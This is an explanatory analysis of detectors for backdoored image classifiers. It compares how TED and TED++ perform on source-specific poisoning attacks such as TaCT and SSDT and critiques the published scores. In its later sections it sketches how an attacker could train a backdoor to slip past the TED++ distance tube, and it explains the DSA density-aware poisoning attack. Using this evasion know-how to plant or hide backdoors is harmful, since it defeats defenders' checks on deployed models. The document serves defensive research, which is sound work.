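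### The mixed activations in the TaCT paper

Tang and colleagues projected penultimate-layer activations onto their first two principal components. In these plots, poisoned and clean activations were separate without cover samples but mixed under TaCT. The mixing need not contradict the idea that poisoned activations are far from clean ones, because this projection, unlike UMAP, can shorten distances but never lengthen them. The separation without cover samples is therefore good evidence that the groups are apart in the full space, while the mixing under TaCT is weak evidence that they are mixed there.

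SCAn's success against TaCT suggests that the poisoned and clean activations were not mixed together in the full activation space. SCAn uses all the dimensions of the penultimate layer, and it detected contaminated classes far more reliably than Activation Clustering, which keeps only ten numbers per activation. Much of the separation must have been in directions that the plot left out.

SCAn scales each direction by its normal variation, so it can detect shifts that are negligible in the Euclidean distance that TED uses. Its success against TaCT therefore doesn't show that TaCT's poisoned activations are unusually far from clean data by that measure.

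The two papers also examine different layers. Tang and colleagues looked only at the penultimate layer, where, according to Le and colleagues, poisoned and clean activations should be close together again. Both descriptions could be right, but neither confirms the other because the attacks, datasets and networks all differ.

One could test this directly, without plots, by measuring the distance at each layer from every test input to the nearest validation input of its predicted class, then comparing the distances for poisoned and clean inputs. Le and colleagues don't report such measurements for TaCT or SSDT.

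### What source dependence changes

The geometry does not depend on the source class, so a poisoned input from a source-agnostic attack can be far from all clean data and still have rank 1. Le and colleagues classify Trojan, the attack in the UMAP plots, as source-agnostic. They say that drifting activations explain TED's failures particularly well for Trojan and two other attacks, Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend, and they do not single out TaCT or SSDT.

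If anything, source dependence may make a low rank less likely, because the network still has to recognise the administrator. If that keeps the poisoned activation's shadow near the administrator's validation photographs, the rank stays high for longer. In the worked example, the poisoned input would then be at (10.4, 50) rather than (0.4, 50), and its rank would be 3.

Source dependence also makes distance harder to interpret. To apply the attacker's rule, the network has to detect the sunglasses on everyone and identify the wearer. Neurons that respond to the sunglasses may therefore be just as active for a colleague in sunglasses whom the network identifies correctly. That colleague's activation could be as far from the clean data as the administrator's, so a limit on distance alone would flag both. This would fit the test in which Beatrix flagged many harmless triggered images under SSDT.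 The problem would be smaller if other neurons responded only to the administrator in sunglasses, because they would push the poisoned activation farther out than the colleague's.

A source-agnostic backdoor rarely causes this difficulty, because nearly every image with a working trigger is an attack. With a source-specific backdoor, the distance may indicate only that the trigger is present, so the detector still needs the rank, or a similar measure, to tell whether the input has moved from one class to another.

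## What the tests show about ranking on source-specific attacks

Three papers report how well TED detects source-specific backdoors, and their results differ widely. In the paper that introduced TED, Mo and colleagues found that it detects TaCT almost perfectly. In October 2025, Le and colleagues wrote that IBD-PSC "struggles to defend against source-specific attacks" and that "TED is no exception". The results in *TED-LaST*, from June 2025, fall between these two.

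### Two results for TaCT

In the original test, TED caught 95% of TaCT's poisoned inputs at a false positive rate of 0.75% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on GTSRB. Catching 99% raised the rates to 2.00% and 0.90%. Mo and colleagues don't give an AUROC for this test, but these figures set a minimum for it. On CIFAR-10, the ROC curve is at least 0.95 high from a false positive rate of 0.0075 onwards, and at least 0.99 high from 0.02 onwards. The area under it is therefore at least

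0.95 × 0.0125 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.982.

The same calculation gives at least 0.989 for GTSRB. With 20 clean inputs per class, Le and colleagues measured only 0.743 on CIFAR-10 and 0.933 on GTSRB. With five per class, they measured 0.686 on CIFAR-10 and 0.844 on GTSRB.

The two CIFAR-10 tests differed in several ways:

| | Mo and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The one from the TaCT paper | ResNet-18 |
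| Layers ranked | Six | Probably many more |
| Clean inputs per class | 20 or 100 | 20, 10, 5 or 2 |
| TED's AUROC | At least 0.982 | 0.743 with 20 per class |

The third row is uncertain because Mo and colleagues mention both 20 images per class and 1,000 images in total. If they used 20 per class, the amount of clean data can't explain the gap, because Le and colleagues used the same amount in their test with the most clean data.

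The difference in networks is a more likely cause of the large disagreement over TaCT. For SSDT and IAD, both teams used 18-layer networks of similar design, and their results roughly agree. On SSDT with CIFAR-10, TED caught every poisoned input in the original test and had an AUROC of 0.9996 in the later one, with 20 clean inputs per class. On IAD, it caught 91.6% with a precision of 99.3% in the original test and had an AUROC of 0.899 in the later one. The agreement on these two attacks also makes it less likely that Le and colleagues ran TED incorrectly.

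The choice of layers probably matters less. In the original tests, it made a large difference only on a four-layer network.

The attacks may also have differed. Le and colleagues don't say how many attack and cover samples they used for TaCT, or which classes were the source and target. If they chose two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, that alone could have lowered TED's score.

Mo and colleagues also tested TaCT on MNIST with a very small network of two fully connected layers. TED detected 99.5% of the poisoned digits, and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless triggered digits and none of the digits without a trigger. So TED can separate inputs on which a TaCT trigger works from those on which it doesn't, at least on an easy dataset. Their plots of TaCT on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB include only poisoned inputs and inputs without a trigger, so they don't show how often TED flags harmless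 triggered inputs on those datasets.

Their comparison with SCAn is weaker than it looks. The false positive rates they list for SCAn at 95% detection are exactly those Tang and colleagues published, so they probably copied them instead of running SCAn again. If so, the two detectors may not have been tested on the same backdoored networks.

### Source-specific and source-agnostic attacks

If source dependence were the main reason for TED's failures, TED should do worse on TaCT and SSDT than on attacks that work on every class. These are its AUROC scores in the tests by Le and colleagues, with five clean inputs per class:

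| Attack | Source-specific? | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDT | Yes | 0.925 | 0.9996 |
| TaCT | Yes | 0.686 | 0.844 |
| Blend | No | 0.992 | 0.932 |
| BadNets | No | 0.968 | 0.957 |
| WaNet | No | 0.965 | 0.914 |
| Adap-Patch | No | 0.864 | 0.943 |
| IAD | No | 0.815 | 0.938 |
| Trojan | No | 0.629 | 0.891 |
| Adap-Blend | No | 0.623 | 0.740 |

TED's two lowest scores on CIFAR-10 are for source-agnostic attacks. On GTSRB, its highest score is for SSDT, which is source-specific.

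In the table, two pairs of attacks have similar triggers but differ in source dependence. BadNets and TaCT both use fixed triggers, and TED did worse on TaCT, the source-specific attack, which suggests that source dependence hurts its performance. IAD and SSDT both use triggers that vary from image to image, but here TED did better on the source-specific attack, SSDT, which suggests the opposite. Both patterns hold on both datasets, and also with 20 clean inputs per class.

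Averages don't support the simple explanation either. Le and colleagues tested eight set-ups, with four validation-set sizes on each of the two datasets. In seven of them, TED's average over TaCT and SSDT was higher than its average over the seven source-agnostic attacks, though only by 0.871 to 0.869 with 20 inputs per class on CIFAR-10. But TaCT alone was below the source-agnostic average in seven of the eight set-ups, so the combined average hides the difference between the two attacks.

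On TinyImageNet, with five clean inputs per class, TED scored 0.756 on SSDT, compared with 0.810 on BadNets, 0.626 on Trojan and 0.585 on Adap-Patch. By this score, SSDT was again easier to detect than some source-agnostic attacks. But at the chosen threshold, TED caught none of the SSDT poisoned inputs, so its F1 was 0.

Three of the four image attacks in the original TED paper were source-specific, and TED did well on all of them. The claim that source-specific attacks defeat TED is therefore too broad. The same claim about IBD-PSC is much more accurate.

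### Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, which Le and colleagues spell Ada-Blend and Ada-Patch, are source-agnostic but use cover samples. Qi, Xie and colleagues designed them to challenge the assumption that poisoned and clean inputs form separate groups in a network's activations.

Both attacks add the trigger to images from many classes, relabel some of them as the target class, and leave the true labels on the rest. They also use only part of the trigger during training. Adap-Blend cuts an overlay into pieces and adds a random selection of them to each image, while Adap-Patch adds one of several small patches to each image. At test time, the attacker uses the whole overlay, or more than one patch at once.

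This works even though the cover samples come from the same classes as the attack samples. In TaCT, the network can fit both kinds of sample by learning who is wearing the sunglasses, but here no such rule separates them. Suppose the overlay has 16 pieces and each training image gets eight of them. If half of these images have the target label and half have their true labels, the network can do no better than treat eight pieces as weak evidence for the target class. The full 16 pieces then provide about twice as much evidence, which is enough to change the prediction.

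Like the source class in TaCT, the partial trigger therefore shapes the training data so that the network doesn't learn to treat every appearance of the trigger as proof of the target class. The tradeoff on CIFAR-10 is a lower success rate, about 87% for both attacks in the tests by Le and colleagues, compared with 99.75% for TaCT. On GTSRB, both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time.

Cover samples alone don't seem to explain TED's low scores on TaCT and Adap-Blend. TED detects SSDT well, even though SSDT also trains on correctly labelled triggered images, and one of its worst results is on Trojan, which has no cover of this kind. On CIFAR-10, TED also scored 0.24 higher on Adap-Patch than on Adap-Blend, although both attacks use the same two techniques.

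### The closest thing to a controlled comparison

The tests above compare attacks that differ in many ways at once. In *TED-LaST*, Mo and colleagues came closer to isolating the source class by building versions of the same attacks with and without source dependence. They used a 20-layer network and 200 clean inputs per class, ten times as many as in the largest validation set that Le and colleagues tried. These are TED's F1 scores on CIFAR-10:

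| Techniques used in training | Any source class | Chosen source classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cover samples | 88.2% | 83.3% |
| Cover samples and partial triggers | 92.2% | 67.1% |

Source dependence lowered TED's F1 by 4.9 percentage points when the attack used cover samples alone, and by 25.1 points when it also used partial triggers. Partial triggers alone did not hurt TED, whose score rose from 88.2% to 92.2% when they were added to an attack that worked on any class. The large loss therefore came from combining source dependence with partial triggers.

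If half of the inputs were poisoned and TED wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, an F1 score of 92.2% would mean that it caught about 90% of the poisoned inputs, and a score of 67.1% would mean that it caught about 53%.

This is the best evidence that source dependence can hurt TED, and the large validation set makes a shortage of clean data an unlikely explanation. But the comparison is flawed because the source-specific attacks used two source classes and two target classes, so the number of targets changed too. A network with two targets has to learn two new rules from the poisoned data, and some pairs of classes may be easier to confuse than others. An attack with one source and one target would have separated these effects.

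The loss also depends on the dataset. On GTSRB, source dependence made little difference to TED's F1, possibly because clean traffic signs of the same class look more alike than birds do, so an input that starts in the wrong class stands out more. Similarly, Le and colleagues found that TaCT reduced TED's performance much more on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB.

The source-specific attack with cover samples alone resembles TaCT, apart from the second pair of classes. The F1 on this attack is 83.3%, well below the about 97% that the original TaCT results imply if half of the inputs were poisoned, but far above the 3.85% that Le and colleagues report for TaCT with five clean inputs per class.

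### How precise the scores are

Le and colleagues don't state how many inputs they used to test TED, but their AUROC scores are strong evidence of the number. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one poisoned and one clean input, that are ranked correctly. With 50 poisoned and 50 clean inputs there are 2,500 pairs, so each correctly ranked pair adds 1/2,500, or 0.0004, to the score, and each tie adds half that.

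All 36 of TED's scores on CIFAR-10, across nine attacks and four validation sizes, are multiples of 0.0004. Its 36 scores on GTSRB are all multiples of 0.0002. This pattern would be very unlikely if the test set had a very different size. Scores for SCALE-UP, STRIP and IBD-PSC in the same paper don't follow it, so the team probably tested those detectors on a different number of images.

The code that Le and colleagues published fits this reading. Its default is 50 test samples, though the instructions don't say whether this means 50 of each kind. The F1 scores fit too. With 50 poisoned inputs,

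F1 = 2 × caught / (caught + false alarms + 50),

and for the scores below, only one pair of whole numbers gives the published figure.

| Test, five clean inputs per class | F1 | Poisoned inputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT, CIFAR-10 | 0.0385 | 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | 0.0370 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| SSDT, CIFAR-10 | 0.8478 | 39 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| TaCT, GTSRB | 0.7229 | 30 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
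| SSDT, GTSRB | 0.9804 | 50 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

These counts are an inference, but if they are right, many of the AUROC scores are imprecise. For n poisoned and n clean inputs and an AUROC of A, a common approximation of the squared standard error is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²,

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With n = 50 and A = 0.686, the standard error is 0.053. A range of two standard errors on each side runs from 0.58 to 0.79, so it isn't clear that TaCT is below the 0.7 that Le and colleagues count as failure. Nor is it clear that TED did worse with five clean inputs per class than with 20, since the difference between 0.686 and 0.743 is only about one standard error.

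Larger differences pass this test. With 20 clean inputs per class on CIFAR-10, TED scores 0.212 lower on TaCT than on BadNets, a difference of nearly four standard errors, and 0.101 higher on SSDT than on IAD, a difference of about three. The gap of at least 0.24 between the two papers' results for TaCT is also much too large to be due to the choice of test images.

### The effect of the validation set

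Le and colleagues attribute much of TED's weakness to small validation sets. The table gives TED's AUROC as the number of clean inputs per class falls.

| Clean inputs per class | CIFAR-10, all attacks | GTSRB, all attacks | CIFAR-10, TaCT | GTSRB, TaCT | GTSRB, Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.743 | 0.933 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.752 | 0.892 | 0.962 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.686 | 0.844 | 0.932 |
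| 2 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.890 | 0.544 | 0.140 |

TED's average score fell little when the number of clean inputs per class dropped from 20 to five, but fell a great deal from five to two. In Le and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, TED had an AUROC above 0.8 on six of the nine attacks with 50 clean inputs, or five per class. These results don't support their general statement that TED's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is below 0.7 with fewer than 100 clean inputs.

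On CIFAR-10, TED scored highest against TaCT when it had only two clean inputs per class, and the rise from 0.686 to 0.890 is about three standard errors. Its score against WaNet on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 0.756 with ten inputs per class to 0.965 with five. More clean data shouldn't make a detector worse, so something other than the choice of test images must be causing large swings.

A likely cause is the choice of validation images. In an attack with one target class, every poisoned input has the same predicted class. With two clean inputs per class, TED therefore compares all 50 poisoned inputs with the same two photographs of the chief executive. If one of these photographs is a hub, which is close to almost everything, all 50 poisoned inputs may get low ranks. If both are unusual, all 50 may get high ranks. Clean test inputs come from many classes, so the effects of individual validation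 images average out.

The standard errors above don't include this source of variation, and Le and colleagues report only one score for each set-up. Repeating each test with several random validation sets would show how large that variation is.

It could also help explain scores below 0.5, such as TED's 0.140 against Blend on GTSRB. TED scored about 0.35 against Trojan and Adap-Blend in the same set-up. With 50 inputs of each kind, 0.140 is about nine standard errors below chance, so the choice of test images can't account for it.

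TED's procedure may also contribute. TED leaves each validation input out of its own list of neighbours, so when the validation set has two inputs per class, a validation input has only one neighbour of its own class, while a test input has two. For GTSRB, such a set has 86 inputs. If neighbours were ordered randomly, the first one of the right class would appear on average at position 43 for a validation input and position 29 for a test input. With 20 inputs per class, the averages would be nearly equal, at 43 and 41.

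The validation trajectories therefore make high ranks look more normal than they should. TED flags trajectories that are unusual in either direction, so a clean sign with very low ranks could be farther from this distorted average than a poisoned sign with middling ones. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for TED's score of 0.9996 on IAD in the same set-up.

### Who ran the tests

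The three papers are not independent. Mo is the first author of both the original TED paper and *TED-LaST*, and Leo Yu Zhang and Wei Luo co-wrote both the original and *TED++*. People who helped develop TED are less likely to run it badly. But the paper with the best results for TED on TaCT introduced TED, and the two with worse results each introduced a replacement for it.

No other team appears to have published a test of TED on TaCT. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) tests TED on a very different kind of attack. Quantization stores a network's weights with fewer digits, and the attack plants a backdoor by controlling how the weights are rounded. TED's detection rate was 9.90% for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 62.56% for the same type of network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For a 16-layer network of another design,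 the rates were 4.00% and 25.16%. These results are another example of how much TED's performance can depend on the network and the data, though they are not direct evidence about source classes.

Such disagreements are common in this field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet benchmark. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which how well the defences worked varied substantially with the set-up. These experiments covered five attacks, including BadNets, Blend and WaNet, but not TaCT or SSDT.

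## Adding a distance limit to the ranking

Ranks ignore distance, so TED++ (Le et al.) measures distance as well. It defines a tube around the clean activations of each class and gives any activation outside the tube the worst possible rank. Inside the tube, ranking works as it does in TED.

### How TED++ works

1. Run the clean validation inputs through the network and store their activations at each chosen layer.
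2. For each layer l, use these activations to estimate a radius τ_l, which reflects how far apart clean activations of the same class are.
3. Run the test input x through the network and note its predicted class c.
4. At each layer, find v*, the validation input of class c whose activation is nearest to that of x.
5. If the distance to v* is greater than τ_l, set the rank to |V|, the total number of validation inputs. Otherwise, keep the ordinary rank R_l(x).
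6. Fit PCA to the trajectories of the validation inputs, and flag x if the reconstruction error of its own trajectory is above a threshold.

In theory, the tube surrounds a smooth surface on which all clean activations of a class lie. A defender with five photographs per person can't determine that surface, so in practice the tube is a set of balls of radius τ_l, one around the activation of each validation input.

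In the earlier two-dimensional example, the target class has validation inputs at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the source class has its own at (10, 0) and (11, 0). The two inputs of each class are 1 apart, so 1 is a reasonable radius. The network assigns all four test inputs below to the target class.

| Test input | Distance to nearest target input | Rank in TED | Rank in TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
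| (0.4, 50) | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| (−1000, 0) | 1,000 | 1 | 4 |
| (10.4, 0) | 9.4 | 3 | 4 |

The limit catches the distant activation at (0.4, 50), which TED could not distinguish from a normal one. It also changes the rank of (10.4, 0), even though that point lies among the clean source inputs, because TED++ measures distance only to the predicted class. An activation outside the tube can therefore still be close to clean data from another class.

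The penalty is slightly worse than any rank TED can give. With ten classes and five inputs per class, the worst ordinary rank is 46, while an activation outside the tube gets 50. In late layers, where the classes form separate clusters, an activation inside the tube nearly always has rank 1. TED++ therefore mostly counts the layers where an input's activation is outside the tube, and the ordinary ranks matter mainly in the early layers, where classes overlap.

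### Three descriptions of the radius

Le and colleagues describe the radius in three ways that don't agree. In their algorithm, each layer has one radius, which the defender computes from the validation inputs before any test input arrives. They give no formula in the algorithm, but in the text they call the radius the maximum "thickness" of the clean activations.

The radius in Equation 4 depends on the test input x. For each class, the equation takes the ⌈mβ⌉ validation inputs nearest to x, where β is a setting between 0 and 1 and the brackets mean rounding up, and finds the largest distance between any two of them. The radius is the largest of these distances over all classes.

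In the text on the ablation experiments, which vary one setting at a time, the radius depends on the neighbour. It is the largest distance from v* to any of its own ⌈mβ⌉ nearest neighbours.

These can give very different results. Suppose the target class has five validation inputs at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20 on a line, and the source class has five at 40, 42, 44, 46 and 48. With the default β of 0.5, ⌈mβ⌉ is 3. A test activation is above position 1.4 on this line.

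| Description | Calculation | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, using the widest class | 20 − 0 | 20 |
| Equation 4 | Larger of 2 − 0 and 44 − 40 | 4 |
| Ablation text | From position 1 to position 3 | 2 |

If the activation is 3 units above the line, it is outside the tube only under the ablation text. At 10 units, it is also outside under equation 4 but still inside under this reading of the algorithm.

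Equation 4 also fails when the defender has two inputs per class. With β at 0.5, ⌈mβ⌉ is 1, so the formula gives the distance from a single input to itself, which is zero. Every test input would then be outside the tube at every layer and have the same trajectory, so the AUROC would be 0.5. Le and colleagues report averages of 0.946 on CIFAR-10 and 0.878 on GTSRB with two inputs per class, so they can't have used the equation as printed with that setting.

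Another problem is that, for an activation inside the tube, the algorithm ranks v* only among the validation inputs of class c. Since v* is by definition the nearest input of that class, its rank is always 1, and the algorithm as written is just a distance test. The equations rank v* among all validation inputs, which is almost certainly what Le and colleagues intended.

The instructions that Le and colleagues published with their code describe TED++ only as TED with "locally adaptive ranking" and give no formula for the radius, so it's unclear which version they ran. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper has to choose a version and may get different scores.

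### Scores on TaCT and SSDT

The next table compares the two detectors on source-specific attacks, with five clean inputs per class. The last column shows how many poisoned and clean inputs TED++ flagged, calculated from its F1 scores assuming that each test used 50 of each.

| Dataset and attack | TED, AUROC | TED++, AUROC | TED++: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 0.686 | 1.000 | 50 / 5 |
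| CIFAR-10, SSDT | 0.925 | 0.998 | 50 / 9 |
| GTSRB, TaCT | 0.844 | 0.917 | 49 / 8 |
| GTSRB, SSDT | 0.9996 | 0.958 | 40 / 5 or 48 / 16 |
| TinyImageNet, SSDT | 0.756 | 0.792 | 40 / 11 |

The largest gain is for TaCT on CIFAR-10, where TED++ separated the poisoned and clean inputs perfectly, whether it had 20, 10, 5 or 2 clean inputs per class. This result is the best available evidence that TaCT's poisoned activations are far from clean target-class activations in at least some layers. If they were close to the source class instead, like the input at (10.4, 0), their ranks would be high and TED should have done well too.

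However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. The original TED also scores trajectories differently, and Le and colleagues don't say which scoring they used when they ran it. They also don't test the distance limit without the ranks, so it's unclear how much the ranks still contribute.

The false alarms are a bigger practical concern. Five out of 50 is a rate of 10%, although with so few images the true rate could be from about 3% to 22%. If one input in 1,000 were poisoned, and a detector caught every poisoned input but had a false positive rate of 10%, only about 1% of the inputs it flagged would be poisoned. The AUROC of 1.000 doesn't reflect these false alarms because they depend on the chosen threshold.

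Le and colleagues also don't report how often TED++ flags harmless triggered images. This matters more for TED++ than for TED, because an image of a colleague wearing the administrator's sunglasses may also produce activations far from the clean data. Beatrix, which measures how unusual an activation is, raised many false alarms on such images.

TED++ is most useful when clean data are scarce. With two clean inputs per class, its average AUROC over all nine attacks was 0.946 on CIFAR-10 and 0.878 on GTSRB, compared with 0.692 and 0.650 for TED. With 20 per class on GTSRB, the gap was much smaller, with TED++ averaging 0.980 and TED 0.952.

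The only test of TED++ by another team appears to be in *TimeGuard*, which adapted it to remove poisoned data before training a forecasting model. On a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit, TED++ scored 0.499 and 0.513 against two attacks, and TED scored 0.528 and 0.495. The attacks altered only 30% of the data's channels (the separate quantities that the model forecasts), so the unaltered channels probably accounted for most of the distances. These results are weak evidence about image classifiers, but a trigger's effect could be diluted in the same way in a layer where it changes only a few of many outputs.

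### The headline gains

Le and colleagues report relative percentage gains, such as "up to 14% in AUROC over the next-best method". On GTSRB, TED++ averaged an AUROC of 0.9575 and IBD-PSC averaged 0.8373, so TED++ scored 14.36% higher in relative terms and 0.12 higher in absolute terms.

TED, not IBD-PSC, was the second-best method on GTSRB. It scored 0.9065, and TED++ scored 0.051 higher, a relative gain of 5.6%. On CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC did come second, and TED++ beat it by 0.078.

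The reported average F1 scores for TED++ are also too high. They are 0.958 on CIFAR-10 and 0.941 on GTSRB, but the nine individual scores for each dataset average 0.921 and 0.914. The reported averages for TED are too high as well, so the error doesn't favour TED++ over its predecessor.

### Where the limit costs accuracy

TED++ did worse than TED on some attacks. With five clean inputs per class on CIFAR-10, AUROC on Blend was 0.992 for TED and 0.921 for TED++, and AUROC on WaNet was 0.965 for TED and 0.917 for TED++. On GTSRB, AUROC on SSDT was 0.9996 for TED and 0.958 for TED++.

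Some of this may be noise. The drop on WaNet is only about 1.4 standard errors, and TED++ did much better than TED on the same attack with 10 or 20 inputs per class. The loss on SSDT is more convincing, because it appeared with all four validation-set sizes and reached 0.135 with two inputs per class. TED already detected this attack almost perfectly, so the limit could hardly improve detection but could still introduce mistakes.

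Unusual clean inputs are the most likely source of such mistakes, which they could cause in three ways. The simplest is that a clean test input, such as a badly lit photograph, falls outside the tube. TED tolerates these inputs, but TED++ gives them the worst rank.

This happens often when the validation set is tiny. Suppose the defender has two photographs of the chief executive and uses the radius from the ablation text, which is the distance between them. A new clean photograph falls outside the tube if the two stored ones are closer to each other than either is to the new one. Each of the three pairs is equally likely to be the closest, so this happens a third of the time at any given layer. Layers are correlated, so some clean photographs will be outside at many layers and others at none. A single radius for all classes, as in the algorithm, would leave fewer clean photographs outside.

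An outlier in the validation set can also widen the tube. In the example with five inputs per class, the target input at position 20 raises the radius under the algorithm from 8, the width of the source class, to 20. Under the ablation text, the outlier affects only activations that have it as their nearest neighbour, but the radius for those is 19. A poisoned activation among them can therefore be very far from the outlier and still count as normal.

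The last way involves PCA. Suppose three of 50 validation inputs are outside the tube at layer 3 and get rank 50 there, while the other 47 get rank 1. The variance of the ranks at that layer is then about 135, probably far more than at the others, so the first principal component points almost exactly along layer 3. PCA can then reproduce a high rank at layer 3 with almost no error, so a poisoned input that leaves the tube only there looks normal.

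Nobody has tested which of these explains the lower scores. An easy first test would be to count how many clean inputs leave the tube at each layer.

### The radius setting and missing classes

A larger β includes more neighbours and generally makes the tube wider. Le and colleagues tried different values against Blend on CIFAR-10 and found that 0.5 to 0.9 worked best. Lower values made the tube too sensitive, and at higher values outliers in the validation set could make the detector fail. They used 0.5 in their other tests.

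This is weak evidence for a setting that the whole method depends on, since it comes from one attack on one dataset. The range is also narrower than it sounds when the validation set is small. With five inputs per class, β = 0.5 and β = 0.6 both mean three neighbours, and the range from 0.5 to 0.9 covers only three different settings.

TED++ needs at least two validation inputs of the predicted class, which a defender may not have. In that case, Le and colleagues replace the predicted class with the most likely class that has enough validation inputs. They tested this by removing up to 40% of the classes from the validation set. The figures are AUROC scores, with five inputs per remaining class on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and two on TinyImageNet.

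| Dataset | Attack | No classes missing | 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-10 | SSDT | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| GTSRB | TaCT | 0.917 | 0.803 |
| GTSRB | SSDT | 0.958 | 0.830 |
| TinyImageNet | SSDT | 0.760 | 0.856 |

Le and colleagues attribute the rise in the TinyImageNet score to less noise in the ranking when there are fewer classes. This explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that TED++ has difficulty with many classes, and a face recognition system may have thousands.

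The replacement could be risky for source-specific attacks when the missing class is the target. Suppose the defender has no photographs of the chief executive. When the administrator arrives in the sunglasses, the system's second guess may well be the administrator, so TED++ compares the new photograph with others of the administrator. The early layers then look normal, and TED++ can catch the attack only in the later layers, once the backdoor has moved the activation away from those of the administrator's other photographs. Le and colleagues don't say whether the target class was ever among the missing ones.

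Clean inputs from missing classes should also be a problem, because TED++ compares them with the wrong class throughout. Le and colleagues respond that clean inputs are close to each other even across classes. This may be true in early layers, but a classifier's later layers have to separate the classes.

### What an attacker who knows about the tube would do

To get past TED++, an attacker has to keep the poisoned activation within the radius of a clean target-class activation at most layers, and keep the ordinary rank low as well. An attacker who controls the training run could add a penalty such as

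Σ_l [ max(0, d_T − τ_l) + max(0, d_T − d_O) ],

where d_T is the distance at layer l to the nearest clean activation of the target class, and d_O is the distance to the nearest one of any other class. The d_T − d_O term is the nearest-neighbour loss that Mo and colleagues tried against TED, and the d_T − τ_l term keeps the activation inside the tube. The attacker doesn't know which validation inputs the defender holds, but can estimate the radius from other clean data and aim for something smaller.

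The tube is in one respect easier to train against than the rank, because distance provides a usable gradient. Keeping an activation inside the tube at every layer is still hard, because the network has to move the administrator's photograph from one class to another while staying close to the clean data. In a source-specific attack, it also has to separate the administrator in sunglasses from colleagues in sunglasses.

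The attacker could also make the tube wider instead of moving the poisoned activations into it. Suppose one output of a layer varies between 0 and 1,000 depending on some irrelevant detail of the image, and has no effect on the next layer. This output dominates every distance, so clean activations of the same class are typically hundreds of units apart, and the radius is hundreds of units too. A trigger that shifts an activation by 50 units in another direction raises a distance of 200 to only 206. A detector that scales each direction by its normal variation, as SCAn does, would resist this attack better than one that uses plain Euclidean distance.

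Le and colleagues don't test any attack designed to evade the tube. The closest they come is Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, on which TED++ scored 0.931 and 0.996 on CIFAR-10 with five inputs per class. Those attacks were designed to keep poisoned and clean activations from forming separate groups, but not to stay within a set distance at every layer. From results like these, Le and colleagues conclude that a poisoned input's path through the network "inherently differs" from a clean one's, and that nobody has yet built an attack whose activations are perfectly inseparable. But an attacker only needs to keep activations inside the radius at enough layers, which doesn't require perfect inseparability. TED also proved more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than Mo and colleagues first reported.

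### The density-aware attack

A more recent attack goes in the opposite direction and deliberately moves triggered inputs away from clean data. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, ask where an attacker should place triggered images so that the backdoor works well and clean accuracy stays high. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the training data, q(x) the probability of the target class according to a clean classifier, and r(x) how common the image x is among clean images relative to triggered ones. An ideal classifier trained on the poisoned data gives the target class the probability

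P(target | x) = [ (1 − ρ) · r(x) · q(x) + ρ ] / [ (1 − ρ) · r(x) + ρ ].

Suppose 1% of the data is poisoned, and a clean classifier would never assign x to the target class, so q(x) = 0. If x is equally common among clean and triggered images, the probability of the target class given x is 1%. This probability rises to 50% if x is 99 times rarer among clean images than triggered ones, and to 99% if x is 10,000 times rarer. The attacker should therefore choose triggers that produce images rarely found in clean data.

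Wang and colleagues train one network to estimate the density ratio r(x) and another to generate a trigger for each image, alternating between the two. The trigger may change each pixel value by at most 4/255. The attacker then poisons the training data and needs no control over the training run. The backdoor works on every class except the target, so it is not source-specific.

The main benefit for the attacker is that the backdoor is hard to remove. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. After a defender retrained the network on clean data with a method called feature shift tuning, it still succeeded 79.4% of the time, compared with at most 8.6% for the six other attacks. Wang and colleagues explain that clean data provide little information about regions where clean data are rare, so retraining barely changes the network's behaviour there.

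They also report that the attack evades Neural Cleanse and STRIP. SampDetox, which tries to detect and remove poisoned samples by perturbing them, cut the attack's success rate to 17% on CIFAR-10. They did not test the attack against TED, TED++ or any other detector based on nearest-neighbour distance, and nobody else appears to have either.

TED++ may miss this attack, even though the attack pushes inputs towards the regions that a tube is meant to exclude. Wang and colleagues estimate density on the images, not on the network's activations, and an image can be very improbable without being far from clean ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the trigger changes all of them by the maximum of 4/255, the image moves by √3,072 × 4/255, or 0.87. Two unrelated images are about 20 apart if their pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. Even if the nearest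 clean image is only 10 away, a shift of 0.87 at right angles to the line between the two images raises the distance to just 10.04, which no reasonable radius would exclude.

The network has to amplify this small change somewhere for its prediction to change. If the amplified activation leaves the tube before it reaches the target class, TED++ should detect it. If the network moves the activation directly from one clean region to another, TED++ can use only the ranks to detect it.

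A source-specific version would be harder to build. Cover samples also carry triggers, so they may occupy the same sparse region as the attack samples, but with their true labels. Moving both groups away from clean data doesn't help the network tell them apart, so the attacker would also have to place the administrator's triggered photographs away from everyone else's. Both groups might then look equally abnormal in a distance test.

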